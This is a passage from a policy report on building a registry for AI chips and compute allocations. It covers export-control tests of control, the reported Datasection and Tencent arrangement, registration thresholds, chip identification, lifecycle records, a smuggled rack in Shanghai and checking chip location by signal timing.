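The tenant or the tenant's customer will operate most clusters, but sales and property records are least likely to name these two parties.

### What the law counts as control

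Legislators and regulators rarely go through so many roles. They choose a test that a compliance officer can apply to a set of documents.

One common test uses a shareholding threshold. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, which never took effect, a customer's beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. Suppose five investors each own 20 per cent of a company that rents chips, and four of them always vote as the fifth tells them to. None of them reaches 25 per cent. The fifth ought to count under "substantial control", but the proposal's list of definitions doesn't explain that phrase, and the cloud seller would have to learn of the investors' private understanding. The test can also count someone who exercises no control as a beneficial owner, such as a person who inherited 30 per cent of the company and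 has never attended a meeting.

US chip controls mostly use a different test, based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May that the company's own location makes no difference, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. The test works poorly for NeXPower Japan. If NeXPower rented chips in Osaka, and Caixin is right about who controls it, a strict reading would still class it as Japanese, because the person at the top is not a company and has no headquarters.

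Law firms disagree about how strictly to read the test in the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight think a note to the rule seems to extend "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. Jones Day describe the rule as reaching companies that people or firms in the listed countries own or control. But BIS's summary defines the restricted companies by headquarters and ultimate parent, and mentions ownership or control only when describing the checks suppliers must make. A supplier could therefore have to check whether Alice Huang controls a tenant, yet be unsure whether the supplier needs a licence if she does.

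The headquarters test can also be too broad for a registry. ByteDance has sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder, and the test counts all of them as Chinese. This makes sense for export control, since the parent can ask any of them for its results. But it doesn't help a regulator find out which team decides what the chips run.

The newest test is based on use. Under BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule, the test is whether a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute. This doesn't account for the data centre's size. If one restricted company rents 40 per cent of a site with 100,000 H100s and another rents 60 per cent of a site with 1,000, only the second is a primary user, even though it has 600 chips and the first has 40,000. The separate threshold of 12 million TPP in the November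 2026 rule gives the opposite result. The first company's supplier needs a licence because the company has about 633 million TPP, while the second company, with about 9.5 million, is below the threshold.

The answer also depends on which total the fraction is taken from. Holland & Knight explain that, for the 12 million threshold, BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which are separate sites whose networks let them work as a single pool. Nvidia reportedly uses revenue instead. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue from customers outside China. A company with ten sites could meet that condition and still give one of them entirely to a Chinese tenant. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly passed on the condition by word of mouth, so outsiders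 have no text to check it against.

### Datasection's chips in Osaka

Datasection, a Tokyo company, used to sell data analysis and marketing services. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that Datasection signed a $406 million contract in July 2025 with "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers". Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Blackwell B200 chips for a data centre near Osaka. A second contract, for $800 million, followed for a site in Sydney, where the first 10,000 chips were to cost $521 million.

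Datasection did not name the customer. According to Wccftech, people familiar with the arrangement told the Financial Times that the customer was the Chinese group Tencent, which dealt with Datasection "via a third party". ServerNews identifies the third party as NowNaw, another Tokyo company, and describes its role as protecting data. Asianet Newsable reports that when Barron's asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, about Tencent, he replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no."

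Reports disagree even on where the chips are. UDN's *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及*, a Taiwanese article, puts about 15,000 of them near Osaka. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which follows Barron's, splits the 15,000 between Osaka and Sydney. The second version fits the purchases better, since the two purchases, of 5,000 and 10,000 chips, add up to 15,000.

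Now suppose a registrar has to enter a controller for the 5,000 chips in Osaka.

| Test | Controller entered | Country entered |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Datasection | Japan |
| 25 per cent or substantial control of the direct customer | The individuals behind NowNaw, whom the reports do not name | Unknown |
| Headquarters of the direct customer | NowNaw | Japan, unless it has a foreign ultimate parent |
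| More than half of the site's compute | Tencent, if the reports are right | China |

Every line could be accurate. Tencent can't appear on the second line because a beneficial owner has to be an individual. The 2024 proposal's duties on foreign resellers wouldn't have helped either, because they covered only American cloud services and NowNaw was reselling a Japanese company's services.

On the third line, the headquarters test gives Japan if the registrar applies it to Datasection or NowNaw, and China if the registrar applies it to Tencent. The fourth line depends on the Financial Times' claim that Tencent was the only user of the Osaka site. Tencent would also be far above the 12 million TPP threshold, since 5,000 B200s would total about 79 million TPP even if each scored no higher than an H100.

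The legally relevant answer changed although the chips did not move. According to ServerNews, Datasection said that the Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. In 2025 a registrar could reasonably have written "Datasection, Japan" and looked no further. In November 2026, BIS announced its reading of the 2023 rule, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says will probably surprise many companies in the region. Under that reading, the same entry omits the most important party.

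The owner has some power over the tenant, since Datasection can reportedly end the agreements if US rules change. The company expected demand to be strong enough that it could easily find new customers, with operations stopping for "say, a week" at worst. In November 2026 it cut its revenue forecast for the year to March 2027 by 89 per cent, from 162.2 billion yen to 17.3 billion. UDN reports that a large Chinese customer had cancelled orders, while Datasection blamed delays at three data centres and slow progress on other big projects. If UDN is right, the tenant had a great deal of influence over Datasection without owning any of its shares or any of the chips.

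### Who decides inside the company

An entry that names the right company still doesn't show which people there are in charge of the chips. Many large developers own their clusters or belong to a group that does, so no outside contract records who may use them. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should cover this internal supply, so that an AI company can't escape them by calling its use internal or by failing to identify itself as its own customer.

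If the head of research at an AI company approves a training run on 30,000 chips for sixty days, the chief executive can order her to stop it, and the board can tell the chief executive to give that order. An infrastructure engineer with administrator access can stop the run in a minute without anyone's permission, though he might be fired for it. A safety manager who has written authority to halt the run, but no password, has to find that engineer and persuade him to stop it.

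Published accounts of how AI companies divide their chips are scarce, and most are interviews or leaks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 podcast interview that senior executives split the company's chips between research and products, the heads of research divided up the research share, and a small operations team moved chips to new work as projects ended. Google Brain, formerly one of Google's main AI research groups, seems to have worked more like a market. David Luan, who used to work there, told the Latent Space podcast in 2024 that researchers had credits to spend on chips, and that anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade many colleagues not to use theirs. On his account, no researcher could commit a huge cluster alone, although a senior executive could presumably have overridden the market.

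The official allocation may also differ from the real one. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By that account, a registry that copied the announcement into an allocation field would have greatly overstated the team's compute.

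The power to overrule is just as hard to determine from a company's governing documents. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which also supplied the company's computing, and Altman was back within a week. The board could formally countermand any training run, but it probably could not have enforced an order that Altman, the staff and Microsoft all opposed.

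For very large allocations, a registry should ask who may approve the run, who may stop it, and who has the technical ability to stop it without asking anyone. The answers can be job titles, which change less often than the people who hold them. To test the answers, an inspector could pick an earlier large run that the company cancelled or cut back and ask who made the decision and who carried it out. The inspector should choose the run, because the company would choose a flattering one. This test works only if the company has cancelled or cut back a large run, which a young company may not have done.

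### Separate fields for separate roles

A single "controller" field is easy to fill in and sort by, and officials can use it to see whom to call when something goes wrong. With seven fields, the registrant must find and update seven pieces of information, some of which, such as the tenant's customer, it may have no way of knowing. Companies will also object that the seven fields together expose business relationships that a firm like NowNaw may exist to keep private.

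Separate fields for each kind of controller are better than a single field, mainly because the registry's users need to identify different parties. In an emergency, an official needs whoever can cut the power or stop the job. An export officer needs the tenant and its ultimate parent, and an inspector needs the facility operator to let her in. If the form has room for only one name, the registrant has to guess which user will need it, and a registrant with something to hide can pick whichever true answer looks most harmless.

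The legal tests also change quickly. In under two years, BIS introduced a scheme built around separate roles, repealed it, and reinterpreted an older rule so that heavy remote use counted. A registry that had stored only the answer to one test would have needed new filings after each change. If a registry records who holds each role, officials can apply a new test to existing records.

Here is what Datasection's entry for Osaka might look like, filled in from press reports alone.

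| Role | Party | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Title owner | Datasection | Reported purchase |
| Lender | Unknown | – |
| Facility operator | Unknown | – |
| Administrator access | Unknown | – |
| Cloud seller | Datasection | Reported contract |
| Tenant | NowNaw | Unnamed sources |
| Tenant's customer | Tencent | Unnamed sources; Datasection neither confirms nor denies it |

Three of the seven lines are unknown, which gives an official a list of questions to put to Datasection. The form should require registrants to write "unknown" where they don't know, rather than fill the space with the owner's name. Unknowns will be common at first. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects in their data. Each line also needs dates and the quantity of chips it applies to. It needs its own grade (recorded, corroborated or verified) because Datasection's purchase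 may be easy to confirm while Tencent's use of the chips is not. A linked register of parties should hold the ultimate parent and beneficial owner of the owner, the tenant and the tenant's customer, so that a company with fifty clusters files these details once.

The strongest objection to listing many parties in an entry is that none of them may feel responsible for it. The November 2026 rule already has this weakness. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a change of tenants makes a licence necessary, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get it. Each of them may assume that another will apply. A registry can avoid this by making one registrant, whatever its role, answer for the whole entry, while the other parties confirm the lines about themselves. The abandoned US programme did something similar. According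 to the conditions on CustomsMobile, restrictions on training the most advanced models bound an approved company and all its parents and subsidiaries, so a group couldn't escape them by moving the work to a sister company.

The central registry should not record who submits each job. A large cluster may run thousands of jobs a day, and the names would amount to a record of individual engineers' work that a government or a thief could misuse. The cloud seller or the company can keep the names in its own logs and produce them when an investigator asks about a specific run.

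## Deciding what to register and keeping each record current

Besides a form with a line for each role, a registry needs a rule for which companies have to fill it in. Setting the threshold high lets anyone with something to hide stay below it, but lowering it fills the registry with universities that own a single server. Entries also go out of date, because companies sell, lease, repair and scrap chips after registering them.

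### Where to set the threshold

A registry could require an entry for every chip above a certain TPP. This would be simple for manufacturers, who know each model's score, but the score doesn't separate AI chips from gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, has a TPP of about 5,300. The A100, the H100's predecessor, which developers bought in bulk to train large models, has a TPP of 4,992. A threshold low enough to include the A100 would require people who own an RTX 4090 for gaming at home to register, so the law would also have to specify what a covered chip is designed or sold for.

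The alternative is to add up all the chips that a party holds or uses. The US remote-access rule has a total of this kind, 12 million TPP, though it counts only the computing that restricted companies can get from a data centre. National Law Review converted this figure into hardware for several products, which BIS had not done. The last column below shows the same conversion for the 26.9 million TPP in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

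| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million | Units needed to exceed 26.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1,700 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1,286 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 748 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 499 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 | 11 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 | 7 |

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the Diffusion Rule let a recipient receive 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, in any number of shipments. A buyer could therefore have collected about 5,100 H100s in three years. The 2026 figure instead limits how much computing restricted companies can use at one time, whenever the chips arrived. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, also had a much lower threshold for notice. According to JD Supra,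 BIS had to receive notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, and 203 H100s or a single GB300 rack would have met that threshold.

Power is easier to observe from outside, since an electricity company usually meters the site. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS told exporters to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt threshold would be close to the 12 million TPP figure if every chip were an H100. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a megawatt of computing equipment runs 800 H100s, which have a total TPP of 12.7 million. A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so the same megawatt runs eight racks with a total TPP of 20.7 million. As chips become more efficient, an operator can fit more computing under a fixed power limit.

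The regulator would also have to say where to measure power. If cooling and other overheads use a quarter of a site's power, a megawatt measured at the grid connection runs only about 600 H100s.

A rental threshold for tenants should have two parts, one for the number of chips rented at any moment and one for the chip-hours used over a period such as ninety days. The first part alone isn't enough, because a tenant that keeps 700 H100s for a year never exceeds 12 million TPP but gets about 255,000 H100-days of computing. By Shavit's figures, that is seventy times what a GPT-3-sized training run would need with the chips running at their peak rate.

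Estimates of how many registrants each threshold would cover are rough, but Epoch AI's worldwide chip count sets some limits. About 4.5 million frontier chips in that count have no named owner. If each were equivalent to one H100 and every holder had exactly 758, there would be about 5,900 holders. The true number is probably far lower, because some hold tens of thousands of chips and others only a few. The ceiling for tenants would be higher, because the big cloud companies also rent out their chips. But at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and not many customers can pay that.

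| Threshold | Who would register | Rough guess at the number worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Any data-centre AI chip | Every holder | Tens of thousands |
| 12 million TPP held | Companies with a few hundred chips or more | Several hundred to 2,000 |
| 26.9 million TPP held | Somewhat larger companies | A few hundred to 1,000 |
| 1 megawatt of computing equipment | Facility operators, with or without AI chips | Several thousand to more than 10,000 |
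| 12 million TPP rented | Large cloud customers | Several hundred to 2,000 |
| About 101,000 H100s in one cluster (the 2024 US proposal's figure) | The largest developers and cloud companies | One or two dozen |

A low registration threshold makes sense for chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for one because registration costs little and makes it much easier to extend oversight to the same chips later if they prove more dangerous than expected. A registrar can easily delete an unneeded entry but may never find a chip that nobody registered at the start. Manufacturers could also file most of the first entries, leaving small owners with little to do.

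Allocations need a higher threshold because a cloud company may make thousands a day, and filing each one takes work and reveals part of a customer's business.

### Adding up capacity across sites

Suppose a restricted company rents 700 H100s at each of ten data centres outside the United States. Each site provides it with 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit, and the ten together provide 111 million. To catch this, BIS adds up the TPP of linked data centres. According to National Law Review, the link can be digital, so the sites need not be close together or share a private cable. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of chips too small to matter alone (5,000 each, for example) could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

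The BIS test works only if somebody knows the sites are linked. If the ten sites belong to ten cloud companies and the tenant joins them with its own software, each company sees only its own 700 chips and has no obvious reason to apply for a licence. Only a registry that receives reports from all ten can add up the rentals. It would have to total them under the tenant's ultimate parent, because otherwise the tenant could avoid being counted as one customer by renting through ten subsidiaries.

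To detect a large amount of compute split among suppliers, the registry has to receive entries for amounts well below the total it is meant to detect. If cloud companies had to report every rental above 1.2 million TPP (76 H100s), a tenant that wanted 12 million TPP without appearing in the registry would have to split its work among at least ten suppliers. It could still do so, but it would have to sign ten contracts and answer ten sets of KYC questions, and its work would run more slowly.

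Owners can also spread their chips across many sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bar signatories from housing AI chips in more locations than inspectors can monitor, and the treaty's technical body could tell a country to consolidate. The treaty also discourages housing AI chips in the same building as ordinary computers, because separating them would make chip counts and power figures easier to interpret. A commercial registry could hardly demand consolidation or separation, because companies choose sites to suit their customers and electricity prices.

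### An objection to compute thresholds

Some critics think governments should not base reporting on compute at all. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), responded to the US reporting proposal of September 2024 in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. It called compute a poor measure of a model's risk, since a model that took a lot of compute may be harmless while a smaller, better one is dangerous. It wanted the threshold to depend on a model's performance and to change as capabilities and risks changed.

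That is a good argument against using compute to decide which finished models are dangerous, but a weaker one against a registry of hardware. Nobody can measure the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet, and one purpose of registering chips and allocations is to know who could train a large model before they do. Scher and Thiergart claim only that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy" for risk, and they use it partly because the field doesn't yet understand safety well enough to regulate it directly. The center also agreed that collecting data would help the US government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities, which is most of what a registry can offer.

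The objection does show that a regulator should not treat everyone below the threshold as safe. A developer with a better training method may need only a few hundred chips, and the registry would then hold little information about it. Performance tests on finished models could fill part of that gap, but they belong in a registry of models.

The center's other complaint was that open-source models often have no clear owner, so it is hard to report who owns or possesses them. This matters less for compute, because a project that rents 1,000 chips has an account in somebody's name and an invoice that somebody pays. Volunteers who each contribute a home computer would escape registration, though they would struggle to match a large cluster.

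### How to identify a chip

A registry needs to distinguish between chips of the same model. Serial numbers are the cheapest way to do this, but anyone who has seen one can print it on another machine's label or type it into a document.

A built-in secret key is harder to copy. When the manufacturer creates the chip, it sends the registry a matching public key. The registrar can later send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key, and use the public key to check the signature. The number is new each time, so an old reply can't be reused. But somebody who has extracted the secret key can sign in the chip's place. A correct reply therefore shows that either the chip or someone with its key can be reached over a network, but it doesn't show which building the chip is in.

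The remaining method uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint. For example, when some memory cells receive power, each settles at 0 or 1 depending on its flaws, and the resulting pattern differs between chips but stays nearly the same for any one chip. The factory records this pattern, and years later an inspector can measure the chip again and compare the two. The inspector has to accept a near match because heat and age change the pattern slightly. Chips already sold have no factory pattern on file, so measuring one now only lets an inspector confirm at later visits that it is the same chip.

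*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests either a unique digital ID or a physical one added during production. A sensible registry would use serial numbers for everyday filing, keys for routine remote checks, and fingerprints only for inspections where somebody suspects a forgery.

The registry also has to record which chips are in which machine. A GB300 NVL72 rack has its own serial number, and each tray inside may have one too, but a technician can move the trays to another rack. If the registry records only the rack's number, a buyer can keep an empty or half-empty rack for inspectors and use the chips elsewhere.

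Some designers would put these records on a blockchain, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. This would make entries hard to alter after filing, but it would not correct any that were false to begin with.

### From packaging to scrap

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip registry to the accounting that inspectors use for nuclear material, in which every gram has a known holder from production to disposal. Chips change owners and move between machines more often than nuclear material is transferred, so most of the work of running a registry is updating its records.

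| Event | Who files | Who confirms | What the registrar changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Chip designer | Packaging company | Opens a record with the model, TPP, serial number and public key |
| Assembly | Server maker | Chip designer | Links the chips to a server or rack |
| Sale or resale | Seller | Buyer | Title owner |
| Import | Importer | Customs | Country and date of entry |
| Installation | Title owner | Facility operator | Site, position and network links |
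| Lease | Cloud seller | Tenant | Opens an allocation |
| Repair | Repairer | Title owner | Closes the failed chip's record and adds the replacement |
| Scrapping | Title owner | Recycler | Marks the record as closed |
| Late registration | Current holder | Manufacturer, from its sales records | Opens a record with a gap in its history |

Packaging is a better point to start registration than the etching of the silicon because one finished chip can contain several dies (pieces of silicon). A B200 has two large processor dies, so a registrar who counted dies would count it twice. The packaging company should report chips that fail their tests as well as those that pass. Otherwise, a designer could write off working chips as defective and sell them unregistered.

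Both the buyer and the seller need to file a record of each sale. If only the seller had to file, a smuggler could record a sale to a reputable company that had never heard of the chips. A reseller could scan the label on each machine without unpacking it or switching it on, and leave the key check until installation.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that customs officers inspect shipments, check them against the registry and seize undeclared hardware. Officers with scanners could check shipments quickly if the shipping papers listed serial numbers, but this is rarely required now. The paper also proposes that the registry record each chip's declared use and automatically flag anything odd, such as a chip registered by one laboratory that starts reporting use from another region.

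Repairs deserve more attention because an owner could report that a working chip has failed, keep it and receive a replacement. The original chip would then no longer appear in the registry. If 3 per cent of chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 chips receives 3,000 replacements, about four times the 758 H100s in BIS's threshold. The repairer should therefore take back the chip reported as failed, or at least test it, before the manufacturer sends a replacement.

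False reports of scrapping have the same effect. The draft treaty forbids countries from destroying AI chips without oversight, presumably for this reason. A commercial registry could accept a certificate from an approved recycler for small numbers of chips and send an inspector for large ones. It should also keep the public keys of chips reported as scrapped, because a later signature from one of them would be strong evidence of fraud.

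Late registration covers the millions of chips already in use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects a census based on chip makers' records to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export rules already require them to keep records. That is plausible for chips owned by Amazon or Microsoft, but much less so for those with smaller or unknown holders, which are the ones smugglers are likely to have handled. In a census, the current holder files the serial numbers and the manufacturer states who first bought the chips. If the two names differ, the record should mark the ownership in between as unknown rather than guess at it. If two holders file the same serial number, at least one of them has a copy or a false document.

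### What happens if nobody registers a sale

A government can make registration a condition of owning chips, as England does with land. A buyer of registered land doesn't get legal title until the Land Registry records the sale. Alternatively, a government can let unreported sales stand but fine the seller, as Britain can when someone sells a car without telling the licensing agency.

Making unregistered sales void would have little effect on smugglers, because a chip works just as well for someone with no legal title to it. The rule would mainly hurt honest buyers and lenders who relied on a seller's promise to file. It would also be hard to apply to a sale between two foreign companies, whose own courts might recognise the sale anyway.

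A better rule for ordinary commerce would let the sale stand but keep the seller responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms the transfer. The seller would then have good reason to report a buyer who never confirms. Manufacturers could also press buyers to confirm by refusing repairs and software support for chips whose holder doesn't match the registry.

A treaty against dangerous AI development would need tighter control of transfers. Under the draft treaty, countries must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad. The technical body must approve the transfer before the chips move, and inspectors may watch. In an emergency that involves safety or security, a country can move chips first and give notice as soon as practicable. Two weeks' notice is reasonable for moving a whole cluster, but it would be a nuisance when replacing a failed chip, unless the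 site kept registered spares.

### Two sample entries

The invented entry below is for a batch of chips. Most of its fields come from the monthly US shipment report that National Law Review summarised. It adds serial numbers, a site and the network links between machines, which the draft treaty's register would include. A real entry would also list the lender, the facility operator and the other roles.

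| Field | Chip batch | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 576 B200s in eight GB200 NVL72 racks | Corroborated by the server maker's sales records |
| TPP | 36,000 per chip, 20.7 million in total | Corroborated by the manufacturer's specification |
| Identifiers | Eight rack serial numbers, with a file of 576 chip serial numbers and public keys | Verified for 60 chips, which signed a random number |
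| Title owner | Harbour Compute, Ireland | Corroborated by the seller |
| Site | Hall 2, site code IE-0417 | Corroborated by the facility operator |
| Network links | All eight racks joined, no fast link to another site | Recorded |
| Last event | Installation, 12 January 2027 | Corroborated by the facility operator |

An allocation entry draws on the batch. Harbour Compute rents out most of the chips for sixty days:

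| Field | Allocation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Larkfield AI, France | Corroborated by the tenant |
| Tenant's customer | None declared | Recorded |
| Amount | 512 of the 576 chips, or 18.4 million TPP | Corroborated by the tenant |
| Period | 1 March to 29 April 2027, or 737,280 chip-hours | Corroborated by the tenant |
| Purpose | Training a new language model | Recorded |
| Authorised by | Larkfield's head of research | Recorded |
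| Able to stop it | Larkfield's infrastructure lead; Harbour's duty engineer | Recorded |

The other 64 chips also need an entry, even if it is only "idle" or "small customers". Otherwise Harbour could report one respectable tenant and leave the rest of the batch unexplained.

The purpose line is the weakest because nothing else in the filing can be used to check it. It would be more useful if registrants had to choose from a short list, such as training a new model, adapting an existing one, running a finished one, or work unrelated to AI. A registrant can call almost anything "research", but a false choice from the list is at least a clear misstatement that a regulator could punish. An investigator can use the authorising person's job title to find someone to question.

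Public research programmes already publish similar entries. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which manages Europe's shared supercomputers, both grant researchers computing time and list the projects they support. EuroHPC's lists typically give the project, the lead researcher and institution, the machine, the computing time granted and the period. That covers nearly everything in the Larkfield entry except who can stop the work.

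EuroHPC usually states awards in node-hours, where a node is one server, so a registry would have to convert them to chip-hours. On a machine with four H100s in each node, an award of 50,000 node-hours comes to 200,000 chip-hours, more than twice what a GPT-3-sized training run would need if the chips ran at their peak rate. The lists show only what was awarded, and a project may use less. They exist because the public pays for the machines and researchers expect publicity. A company training its next product in secret would object to a public list like this, though it might accept one that only the registrar could read.

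### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg's reporters used a serial number in a loan filing to identify Gigabyte as the maker of a GB300 NVL72 rack that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg gave Gigabyte the number and asked who had bought the rack and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy.

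Bloomberg published its report on 27 November. Three days later, with its shares down nearly 6 per cent, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial number to a customer in Malaysia. It still didn't name the customer and did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the rack went to Malaysia legally in late 2025 as a sample unit, and the customer had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations.

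So a record of the first sale already existed, and Gigabyte could find it over a weekend. A registry would have given an official the buyer's name without waiting for a scandal. But that name would have identified only the Malaysian customer. To trace the rack further, the official would also have needed a record of its transfer from that customer to whoever had it next.

A smuggler is unlikely to file that record, but officials could use a registry to hold the last confirmed owner responsible. The Malaysian customer would have confirmed the purchase and registered where it installed the rack. Once the serial number appeared in a Shanghai bank's filing, officials could have told the customer to produce the rack or explain where it went.

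The customer might have an innocent explanation. Gigabyte's spokesman, Vincent Liu, pointed out that a serial number in a Chinese document doesn't prove that the machine is in China, and that somebody might have forged it (聯合新聞網, *伺服器遭轉賣上海？*). If the rack were still in Malaysia, an inspector could confirm this by visiting it and having its 72 chips sign a random number.

Several server makers told 聯合新聞網 privately that it was impractical for them to track machines after a sale, and that Nvidia was best placed to do it because it makes the final decision on which customers are approved. They have a point about Nvidia being better placed to collect the records. A server maker like Gigabyte can report which chips it put in a rack, but it won't know about a resale unless a buyer tells it. Nvidia can require every server maker and buyer to file records as a condition of supply. However, Nvidia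 profits from the sales it would be policing, so it should send the records to a separate registrar.

The case also supports a low threshold for chips. One GB300 rack has a TPP of about 3.9 million. If only parties with more than 12 million TPP had to register, a buyer with this rack and no other large machines would not have had to register.

The reporters had little to trace for another group of servers at the same site because the documents gave no serial numbers. Shanghai Kezhan listed 32 servers there with H200 chips and model names that began with a Gigabyte prefix. Shipping records showed that Kezhan had received an $11 million consignment by air from Malaysia in May 2025. The papers described the goods as "storage chassis", the metal cases for storage servers, at $264,108 each. But the product code was for computing servers, and the price was within the range for servers with H100-generation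 chips. A customs officer might have noticed the mismatch but, without serial numbers on the papers, could not have checked whether the chips were supposed to be in Malaysia.

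## Checking that the listed chips exist and where they are

In the sample entry for Harbour Compute, only the facility operator backed up the claim that the eight racks were in Hall 2. An operator helping to smuggle them could keep confirming this after the racks were gone. A registrar can get better evidence by timing how quickly the chips respond to a signal, or by sending someone to look at them.

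### Timing a signal

If the registrar times the reply when a chip signs a random number, the key check also limits how far away the chip can be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in 2024, compared several ways of locating chips and judged timing the most promising. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how it would work:

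1. A trusted server in a known place opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge, such as a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. The registrar converts the time into a distance.
5. Servers in other places do the same, and the chip should be somewhere within range of all of them.

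Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the possible distance. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres of the server. It is probably closer, because signing takes time and cables don't run straight, but the registrar can't tell how much closer.

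Suppose the chips are registered in Johor and the server is across the strait in Singapore. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take about 20 milliseconds, so a reply in 4 milliseconds rules Hainan out. Erich Grunewald gives a similar Malaysian example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which adds that developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s.

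An owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. Sending the signal through a proxy server has the same effect, since the detour adds time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a reply is too slow to rule out a forbidden location, regulators could assume the chip is there.

The registrar loses some of this protection by relying on average internet speeds. Suppose ordinary traffic covers only 50 kilometres per millisecond of round trip, and the registrar uses that figure to draw smaller circles. A chip 800 kilometres away on a direct private line could answer in 8 milliseconds, and the registrar would wrongly place it within 400 kilometres. O'Gara and colleagues warn that private lines and satellite links could make chips look closer than they are. Radio signals also travel faster than light in fibre, at up to 150 kilometres per millisecond of round trip, so the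 most cautious conclusion from a 4-millisecond reply is that the chip is within 600 kilometres.

That is still precise enough for Johor, but not for a data centre in Hanoi, less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. Even using the fibre figure, a server in Hanoi would have to reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite systems for sites near such borders, though the data centre would probably have to install antennas. Ordinary GPS isn't enough, because an owner can feed a receiver false signals.

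Researchers have also tried to estimate a device's position, not just the maximum distance it could be away. Kohls and Diaz (2022) achieved a median error under 100 kilometres. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China in most cases, but half the errors were larger than the median, so an estimate alone is weak grounds for accusing anyone.

### What a fast reply proves

A fast, correctly signed reply proves that a device with the chip's key answered from within the circle. A circle of 400 kilometres around Singapore also includes Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. In an entry like Harbour's, the registrar could mark "not in China" as verified, but "Hall 2" would still depend on the operator's word.

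The reply also does not show who owns or uses the chip. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance planned to use through Aolani Cloud could all pass this test, because they would be in Malaysia, as declared. Signal timing checks only the location of chips, which Avellar and Grunewald treat as a separate question from whether the companies that acquire or use them are legitimate and what the computing is for.

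A chip can respond only if it has power, a network connection and the right software. A chip being smuggled to Shanghai won't respond, but neither will one that is stored in a warehouse, waiting for repair, or in a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security. If a company lists 10,000 chips and 9,800 respond, the registrar can't conclude that the company smuggled the other 200, but an inspector knows which 200 to ask for. The registry should set a limit, perhaps thirty days, after which the owner has to produce an unresponsive chip or show why it can't. Without a limit, an owner could claim indefinitely that a missing chip was waiting for repair.

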